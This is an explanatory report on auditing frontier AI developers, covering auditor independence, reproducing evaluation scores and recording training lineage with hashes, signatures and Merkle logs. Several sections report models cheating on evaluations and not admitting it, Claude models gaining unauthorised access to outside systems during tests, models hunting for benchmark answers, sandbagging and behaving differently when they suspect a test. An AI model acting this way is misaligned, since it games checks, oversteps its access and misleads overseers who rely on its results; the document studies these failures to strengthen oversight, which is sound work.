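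METR has also criticised Anthropic several times. In its May review of the February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review was useful, but METR examined only a single section and did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal data out of the public report.

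So METR seems able to find and publish real problems, and Gyges goes too far in treating its work as a fig leaf. The comparison with bank supervisors is still misleading, because METR's record only shows how it behaves while it has access and the disagreements are fairly mild. Nobody knows what either side would do if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training its most valuable model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

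The people who talk to evaluators also take risks. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

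The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

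The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has to be able to act against staff who mishandle secrets, but a company that wanted to punish candour would give the same reason. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees will probably tell an auditor less if they are left unsure which conversations are allowed.

A clear rule would help both sides. Because of the pre-approved list that OpenAI introduced for Apollo's pilot about five weeks later, some employees at least know that they may talk, but everyone else may think that they shouldn't. A better rule for an auditor would let every employee speak to the embedded team inside the secure workspace and restrict only what the team can take out or publish.

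### What happened when companies chose and paid their auditors

Other industries have tried most of these arrangements. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services, including consulting. It approved accounts that hid large debts in separate partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen staff destroyed many Enron documents as investigators began to look into the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

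Andersen had good reason to protect its reputation, which was worth far more than one client, but the partners who worked on Enron depended on Enron for their careers. An AI developer's auditors could face the same conflict of interest, particularly if their firm also sells the developer other services. METR avoids the most serious form of this conflict by refusing payment, but commercial firms such as Accenture will need stricter rules.

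In 2002, the United States Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the Act put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. It also required members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them.

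In 2023, the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately select some riskier ones. But 46% is still high for a profession with detailed standards and long experience, and it suggests that the first audits of frontier AI will contain many mistakes that nobody is in a position to find.

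Aviation shows what can happen when the company supplies the inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing aircraft on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about that software. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

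The regulator couldn't stop delegating, because it lacked the staff and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Congress instead required it to approve the individual employees who certify large aircraft on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with their work. Governments have the same lack of staff and expertise with frontier AI. By contrast, OpenAI itself reviews the Transluce staff who will assess it. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but nobody outside would know if it rejected a sceptic.

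Pressure can affect government supervisors too. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and later released secret recordings of her colleagues. She argued that they were too deferential to Goldman, and the New York Fed rejected her account. Evaluators embedded at AI companies will spend months beside people they like and need help from, so they should probably rotate, as lead partners on financial audits do.

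The most direct evidence on payment comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

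The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain all of the improvement. Rechecking also works best when a second team can repeat the measurement. It would suit an AI evaluation with saved prompts and a fixed checkpoint, but a judgement about safety culture is harder to recheck. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

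### Terms that companies could adopt now

Companies that are choosing auditors this month could adopt several of these remedies without waiting for a law. The six that signed the White House accord could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. This would also help in Illinois, where companies will soon have to be audited but will choose and pay their own auditors. Random assignment would be harder to arrange while there are so few qualified teams. A fixed fee and a contract for several years would be a simpler start.

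A company should also give up the right to end an audit silently. The contract could let it stop early, for instance after a security breach, but require both sides to announce that it had done so and why. The same rule should apply to dropping a single question from the audit. Readers know about the cancelled check on computing power only because METR was free to disclose it.

Redactions are a harder problem because a company can have good reasons for them. Publishing details that would let rivals build more powerful models faster could make everyone less safe. But the company shouldn't be the only judge of what needs redacting. A government institute or an overseer of auditors could read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions hid anything that would change the report's conclusions. No such arrangement exists for METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the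 journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the information.

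## Tracing a single evaluation result

An auditor can start with a single evaluation result, the easiest part of a developer's work to trace. Suppose a developer reports that its new model completed 60% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. An auditor can check that number with existing methods if the developer kept the right records and lets the auditor run the model, but determining what the result means for safety is much harder.

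### What the developer has to record

The developer has to keep enough detail for someone else to set up the same test.

| What to record | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint, identified by its hash | Staff may have tested a different version from the one customers use |
| System prompt and safeguards | A classifier that blocks hacking requests could bring a capable model's score close to zero |
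| Tools and the software around the model | A model that can run its code and see the errors usually solves more tasks |
| Task set version | Evaluators repair faulty tasks and add new ones, so scores from different versions may not be comparable |
| Sampling settings | The amount of randomness and the limit on tokens affect how far the model gets |
| Number of attempts | A model with a 30% chance per attempt has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three |
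| Grader | A lenient grader may accept a trick as a solution |
| Raw transcripts | Without them, nobody can grade the attempts again |
| Exclusions | Dropping tasks the model failed raises the score |
| Who ran the test, and when | The auditor needs someone to question and a date to look up in the logs |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash, so an auditor can check whether two enormous files match by comparing their hashes.

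Evaluators who access a model over the internet never handle the model file, so they rely on the company to tell them which version they are testing. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a dated log. OpenAI provided one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, it told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. Unless METR says otherwise, the results in its report date from after that warning.

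Even careful evaluators can leave out a detail as basic as which version of a model they tested. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, had to clarify in an online comment that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking in its GPT-5 evaluation. He agreed that the report should have specified this.

The choice of which tasks to include can change an evaluation result more than a new model does. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Leaving out seven tasks that METR considered faulty raised the newer model's figure by 46 minutes, to 3 hours 28 minutes, while the original difference between the two models was only 25 minutes. The same exclusion raised GPT-5's figure by about the same proportion, so the comparison still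 held. But a developer that excluded the tasks for only the newer model could have made its progress look about three times as large.

### Checking the reported score

The auditor first confirms that the tested model is the one in use. While the auditor watches, company staff can compute the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use and compare it with the hash in the evaluation record. The hashes may differ for an innocent reason, since developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and in that case the auditor should test the compressed copy too. The auditor must also compare system prompts and classifier settings, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

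This step can be important when a model is tested before release. In November, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, based on observations from September 23. METR's longer assessment of Anthropic calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests that the model may have changed before release. METR's findings may well apply to the released version, but an auditor would want the hashes of both versions and a list of any training between them.

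Next, the auditor reruns part of the test with the recorded settings. The auditor should pick the tasks at random, keep the choice secret until the run, and add some tasks that the company has never seen.

The auditor then grades a sample of the original transcripts again, ideally without seeing the first grades. METR had an AI monitor scan 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test. The monitor flagged 27, and staff judged that 14 of them were actual cheating. Those 14 were only about 4% of the runs, but counting them as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

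The grading rule mattered far more when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's time-horizon estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer could publish just one of them without stating anything false, so an auditor should ask for a written grading rule dated before the test.

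Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined in AISI's cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit it, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI uses an automated monitor and reads transcripts by hand, but acknowledges that it could miss cases. Graders also need to look at the work itself. In some runs described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Automatic graders had marked this work as cheating, but peralice at first thought it was honest.

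The last step is to look for runs that the developer didn't report. Each run leaves entries in the logs of the servers that host the model, so the auditor can ask for a list of every test job that used the checkpoint and match the jobs to the published results. Some of the unmatched jobs will be crashes or trials of the test software, but the developer should be able to explain each one.

Even a company that wants to be thorough may not know where all its transcripts are. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company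 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

### When the auditor gets 52%

Suppose the auditor takes the same checkpoint for which the developer reported 60% and runs it on 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, and it completes 52. The auditor has to work out whether the eight-point difference could be luck. If the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on n tasks (roughly, the typical size of a chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is about 4.9 percentage points, so the result is about 1.6 standard errors below the reported score. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, roughly one time in ten.

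With 400 fresh tasks, the standard error is half as large, and the same eight-point difference is about 3.3 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

The auditor learns more by also running the original tasks again. The table shows what each combination of results would justify.

| Result | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| 52% on 100 fresh tasks | The score was lower than the company reported, but chance could explain the difference. The test neither confirms nor refutes the 60% figure |
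| 52% on 400 fresh tasks | The model did worse on the new tasks than the company reported, by more than chance would readily explain. The cause is unknown |
| 52% on 400 fresh tasks and about 60% on the original ones | The company's score is repeatable, but does not carry over to the new tasks |
| About 52% on 400 fresh tasks and on a full re-run of a large original set | The auditor could not reproduce the company's score with the settings it recorded |

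None of these results would justify an accusation of dishonesty. In the third case, the model may have seen the original tasks during training, or the new ones may be harder. An auditor could check by giving both sets to an older model that finished training before anyone wrote the original tasks. If it also does eight points worse on the new set, the new tasks are probably harder. In the fourth case, the company may have reported a lucky run, or someone may have recorded the wrong token limit.

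The calculation also treats the developer's 60% as exact. If that figure came from a random sample of only 200 tasks, it also has a chance error, and the difference falls to about 1.3 standard errors with 100 fresh tasks and 1.9 with 400, the latter just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The auditor can't replace 400 fresh tasks with four runs of each of 100 tasks, because the auditor learns little from repeated attempts at one task about how the model would do on others.

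A matching result has limits too. If the model scored 60% on 400 fresh tasks, the auditor could confirm the reported figure with a margin of error of about five percentage points, but only for tasks of this kind under these settings.

### Why a repeatable score can still mislead

A developer that runs a test several times can publish the best run. If a model's true success rate is 54% and staff test it on five different random sets of 100 tasks, the best of the five scores will be about 60% on average. The record of that run could be complete and accurate without showing that it was the best of five, so the auditor also needs to see the other four.

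When a company tests its model for dangerous abilities, it may prefer a low score, because a high one could require it to add safeguards or delay a release. The easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into the test. Drawing out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, can take weeks of work on prompts, tools and extra training. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

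Auditors can check elicitation by trying to beat the company's score. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. When METR replaced its usual setup with OpenAI's own Codex software, the estimated time horizon fell below an hour, though METR could not use exactly the same tasks. Both checks made it less likely that METR had seriously underestimated the model. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's voluntary code also requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

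Sometimes the tests are too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tests alone.

Test questions in the training data push scores up. An auditor with access to the data can search it for the questions, although a paraphrase or translation is easy to miss. For an auditor without that access, the best check is to test the model on new tasks. Models can also look for answers during a test. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find one benchmark's answers online and decrypt its evaluation data. An auditor would find this kind of cheating in the test transcripts rather than the training data.

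### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this in its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly an awareness of being tested was connected to what the model did. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures exclude transcripts in which the model suspected a test but the judge saw no link to its behaviour.

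The 43% figure also doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which is the main complaint of *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic's results may be too favourable if the model was more careful in those transcripts, or too harsh if it ignored a rule because it thought nothing was real.

Experiments have found effects in both directions. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one test environment.

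In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This could help explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted that the test was about behaviour.

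An auditor can run the same test with and without a hint that the model is being tested, and report both scores. A large difference would be a good reason not to treat either score as a prediction of real use. A small difference doesn't prove that the model behaves the same everywhere, since it may have recognised the test without the hint, or have a hidden behaviour that none of the tasks triggered. The auditor can also build tests from records of real work, which are harder for a model to recognise, and compare the results with the company's monitoring data.

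According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) without substantial further experiments. An auditor with the same doubt should report that the test was inconclusive, even if the model passed.

### What METR had to take on trust

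METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 depended on facts about training that METR could not check. METR used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. But if OpenAI had rewarded the model for innocent-looking reasoning, finding no such signs would have meant little, so METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

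Sato confirmed that METR had redacted the exact wording of that checklist, along with some other details, and said the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. METR published more about the assurances OpenAI gave three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

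OpenAI's answers to these questions were useful because a company is less likely to mislead an evaluator in a specific written statement than to omit an awkward fact. METR also had other evidence, including a close match between the model's score and the long-term trend. But if an answer was wrong, perhaps because the person answering didn't know about an old training run, METR had little chance of discovering the error from outside the company.

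METR's later evaluations still rely on this kind of information, in some cases more heavily. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in an earlier questionnaire. Because cheating had made the time horizon unreliable, METR based its conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests to complement that evidence. METR again based its view of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview, along with the model's strong performance on an AI research task.

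Time partly limits what an audit can establish. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. Harder tasks would let METR rely less on the company's benchmark scores, but they wouldn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic had rewarded during training.

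The problem may become more serious as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because checking requires deep access to internal systems. The embedded evaluators who began work this autumn may be able to check some answers that METR previously had to assume were true. To confirm that training never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, they would need the reward code and grader instructions from every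 training run that shaped the model.

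## Recording the whole training pipeline

Tracing a model back through every training run that shaped it is much harder than checking a test score, mainly because nobody can rerun the whole process. If the developer kept poor records of a test but still has the checkpoint, an auditor can run a similar test within days and use the new result instead. A training pipeline runs for months and splits into many branches, and an auditor who arrives at the end has only the records that people and software made along the way.

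The fullest public accounts come from developers that release their data, code and checkpoints along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, trained a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Training and testing the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The team estimated the cost at $2.75 million, which covers only applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models.

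A frontier model would cost far more to repeat. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens require about 10²⁴ operations. The heaviest duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws start at 10²⁶, about 95 times as much. At the same price and efficiency, repeating a training run of that size would cost about $260 million. The copy would probably not match the original exactly, because small differences in how chips round numbers can add up over a long run. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Google's account of an open model, calls complete reproducibility "a formidable engineering problem".

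Even a modest model like Olmo has a complicated history. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added PDFs, code and other sources, chose a mixture, and pretrained on 3.87 billion documents. The next stage, midtraining, was shorter and aimed to improve skills such as maths and coding. The team tried 25 sources of maths data in 80 short training runs and kept five of the sources. Of the 24 sources in the final midtraining mixture, 20 were synthetic text, mostly written or rewritten by other models. The team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. During fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights.

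### A small lineage graph

Lineage is the recorded chain of data, code, settings and earlier checkpoints a developer used to make a model. A lineage graph shows which files went into each step and which came out. The graph below heavily simplifies Olmo's history and shows the steps in brackets.

```
 web crawl              seed problems + helper model
     |                               |
  [filter]                        [write]
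     |                               |
  web data                      maths data
     |                               |
 [pretrain]                          |
     |                               |
 base model -------------+-----------+
                         |
               +---------+---------+
               |                   |
            [run A]             [run B]
               |                   |
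            model A             model B
               |                   |
               +------[merge]------+
                         |
                    merged model      task set
                         |               |
                         +-------+-------+
                                 |
                     [reinforcement learning]
                                 |
                            final model
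```

The graph contains 11 files and seven steps. For each step, the auditor also needs three records, which are the code version, the settings, and a statement of which inputs produced which output. The auditor therefore needs 32 records to trace the final model, even though the team in this example did everything once and made no mistakes.

Suppose the team tried reinforcement learning with four different settings and kept the best model. Each of the three abandoned runs adds a model, a code version, the settings and a statement, which brings the total to 44. An auditor should ask for these runs, even though a strict lineage could leave them out because they didn't contribute to the final weights. If the chosen model scored highest because it had learned to trick the grader, comparing it with the other three might be the easiest way to notice.

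A model used to prepare training data has its own training history, and if another company made the model, the auditor probably won't be able to see that history. The Olmo team used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Google's Gemma 3 to help decide which PDFs contained private information. Mistakes or tendencies in either model could have affected what Olmo learned.

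In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples. Each batch of attempts changes the weights, and the changed model then makes the next batch. The record therefore has to include the attempts and their scores, and a long run can produce millions of attempts.

### Making the record during training

A developer can make a lineage much harder to falsify by hashing the files, signing a statement for each step, chaining the statements together and logging them straight away. When the merge in the graph above finishes, software hashes model A, model B, the merging code, the settings and the merged model. It writes the hashes, the time and the account that ran the job into a short statement, then signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered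 it since.

Sigstore, an open system for signing software, works in much this way. It signs only the short hash, so the signing itself is quick even for an enormous file, according to *Sentry* (2025). For a large collection, software can hash each file separately and sign a list of the results, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes for models. If someone removed a document from a dataset, the list would show an auditor which file to look at, while one hash for the whole collection would show only that something had changed.

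The statement for the merge also contains the hashes of the statements for run A and run B. Those statements contain the hash of the pretraining statement, and so on back to the web crawl. If someone later edits the record of the filter settings, its hash no longer matches the one in the pretraining statement. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later statement.

The developer holds the keys and could still falsify the signed statements, so it should add each one to a tamper-evident log as soon as the step finishes, and regularly send a short summary of the log to someone outside the company. Otherwise, it could invent a consistent history the week before an audit, with correct hashes and valid signatures. If it has to commit to each step on the day, it must write any false statement before it knows what the auditor will ask.

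### Proving one entry among a billion

A log that records every piece of training data could have a billion entries. A Merkle tree, which is a way of combining hashes, lets an auditor check one entry without downloading them all, and without the developer having to reveal the rest.

Suppose the log has eight entries. Software hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: one of entry 4, one that covers entries 1 and 2, and one that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other hashes in the right order, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

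Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 hashes are enough for a billion entries. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the proof takes 960 bytes.

The auditor must have received the root earlier and kept it, because a developer can always build a new tree from altered entries. Hashes can also reveal which public datasets a developer used, since anyone with a copy of a dataset can hash it and look for the same hash in the developer's statements. To prevent this, the developer can add a secret random number to each item before hashing it and show the number only to the auditor.

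A Merkle proof can show that an entry is in the log, but not that the developer logged everything. The log is still much better than a folder of documents that anyone on the staff can edit. Brundage and colleagues expect such logs only at AAL-4, but a developer could start keeping one now so that auditors have the early entries when they are ready to use them.

### Signatures and bills of materials

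Software companies developed many of these methods because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in components that other companies use. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper from Intel's research labs, discusses two of the main tools. The first, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), gives companies a standard format for recording how they built a piece of software. The paper reported that some developers had begun to use it for fine-tuning models. The second, in-toto, lets a company check that the expected people carried out the expected steps in the right order. Before pretraining, a frontier developer could use it to require a signed statement that each batch of data had been filtered, so that the check would fail if a late batch skipped the filter.

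Model signing is now routine at some companies, though a signature proves much less than a full lineage. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%, contained signed changes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presented a common standard for signing. The chip maker NVIDIA was already using the standard by then, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

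According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a customer can check one of these signatures to confirm that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. But the signature would be valid whatever data NVIDIA trained the model on.

A bill of materials lists a product's ingredients, which makes it closer to a lineage. Manufacturers have long used them, and software companies now write them in standard formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that software bills of materials leave out some of what an AI system depends on, such as datasets and other models. Both formats have begun to add fields for AI, but developers often don't publish enough information to fill them.

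Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automated tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% of the bills listed a dataset, and only 25% included any hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate.

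The tool worked from public pages, so its scores don't show what frontier developers keep internally. It also checked only whether a field had an entry, not whether the entry was true, so a developer could score well even if it named the wrong dataset. Even a complete and accurate list of what went into a model would not show how many runs the team abandoned, or why.

Auditors would find a bill of materials more useful if software wrote and signed it during training. Erfan and colleagues mention one tool, AIBoMGen, that does this and also records hashes of the files involved. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, observe that developers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about data, code or security checks to the files those claims describe.

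### Recording every step with Atlas

Many developers already record much of the information needed for a lineage. Spoczynski and colleagues note that experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases log the settings, measurements and files from each training run in detail. But these records are typically unauthenticated, so an outsider can't tell whether someone edited them later.

Atlas, the Intel prototype, adds that protection. A program runs beside the training software and hashes every file it reads or writes. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that other software on the machine can't read or change. Hardware attestation, as in AVERI's test at Google, confirms what is running there. At the end of each step, Atlas signs a statement with a key from the sealed area, links it to the earlier statements and adds it to a Merkle tree. A prospective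 user of the model can then check the signatures, compare the files with their expected hashes and follow the chain back as far as they like.

The team tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, and Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The same overhead would add up to about $21 million to a $260 million run, but nobody has shown that Atlas works at anything like that scale. The team describes its performance tests as preliminary. It also found that attestation for GPUs was still difficult, and it left better support for training across many machines to future work. Both are serious limitations for frontier developers, which train on thousands of GPUs or similar chips at once.

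### Recording every training example with FG-Trac

Atlas tracks files, and one file can contain millions of documents. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that tracks individual training examples. It logs when the training software used each example and in what role. It stores the root of a Merkle tree on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed.

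FG-Trac also estimates how examples influenced one another. At any checkpoint, training on an example would push the weights in a particular direction, which mathematicians describe with a gradient. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, training on one should also help with the other. FG-Trac measures this at several checkpoints and adds up the results:

influence of j on i = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j)

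Here ℓ is the model's error on an example, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that error, and θ_c is the model's weights at checkpoint c. In one test, the researchers picked a picture of a deer from the training set. Its strongest influence scores, about 9 to 12, were with pictures of other deer, while its scores with pictures of frogs, cats and horses were around −1.6.

The researchers measured FG-Trac's overhead on very small models. For an image classifier that used 60,000 pictures, it made each round of training less than 2% slower and left accuracy almost unchanged. For a medical model that used brain scans, each round took about 2.5 times as long on one dataset and 2.9 times on another. In both cases the trained model made predictions at its normal speed.

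The log for the image classifier reached 1.2 gigabytes after 100 rounds, or about 200 bytes each time the software used a picture. At that rate, a log of every 8,192-token sequence in Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining would take about 134 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. The influence scores would require far more computing than the log. Calculating a gradient for every training sequence takes about as much computing as training on all of them once, so scoring all of Olmo's pretraining data at just one checkpoint would take roughly as much as the pretraining did. A developer can probably log every sequence a large model was trained on, but an auditor would have to limit influence scores to small selections of the data.

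Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac assumes the developer runs it as intended, and that it does not protect against an operator who deliberately bypasses or suppresses the logging before the Merkle root goes onto the blockchain. They suggest combining it with trusted execution environments or other secure hardware. Without such protection, a developer could leave out a whole training run and every Merkle proof would still be valid.

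### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Hashes and logs take little space, but checkpoints take a lot. For each parameter, training software might keep a 2-byte working copy, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages that the optimiser (the part that updates the parameters) uses to calculate how far to move the parameter. That comes to 14 bytes per parameter, so one checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes about 14 terabytes. An auditor can test the model with just the working copy, which takes 2 terabytes, but needs all 14 to resume training from that point, along with the position in the data and the state of the random number generator.

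Suppose a developer trains this model for 100 days and saves a full checkpoint every hour. The 2,400 checkpoints would take up about 34 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them all would cost about $670,000 a month. Keeping one a day would cut this to about $28,000. An auditor who wanted to repeat part of the run might then have to start from a checkpoint saved up to a day before that part, which seems reasonable for such a large saving.

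A real developer would have many runs to store, including abandoned ones, but storage would probably still cost little compared with training. The risk of theft may be the better argument for deleting checkpoints, although a developer could reduce that risk by encrypting the archive and keeping it offline. It should also keep the hashes of any checkpoints it deletes, so that an auditor can at least see that they existed.

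### What fully open models record

Fully open models are the best reference point for how much of a training pipeline a developer can record. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute published the cleaned source data, the data mixtures for each stage, the filtering and training code, the training logs and all intermediate checkpoints of the base models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage through reinforcement learning, plus the settings, data mixtures, training code and evaluation methods.

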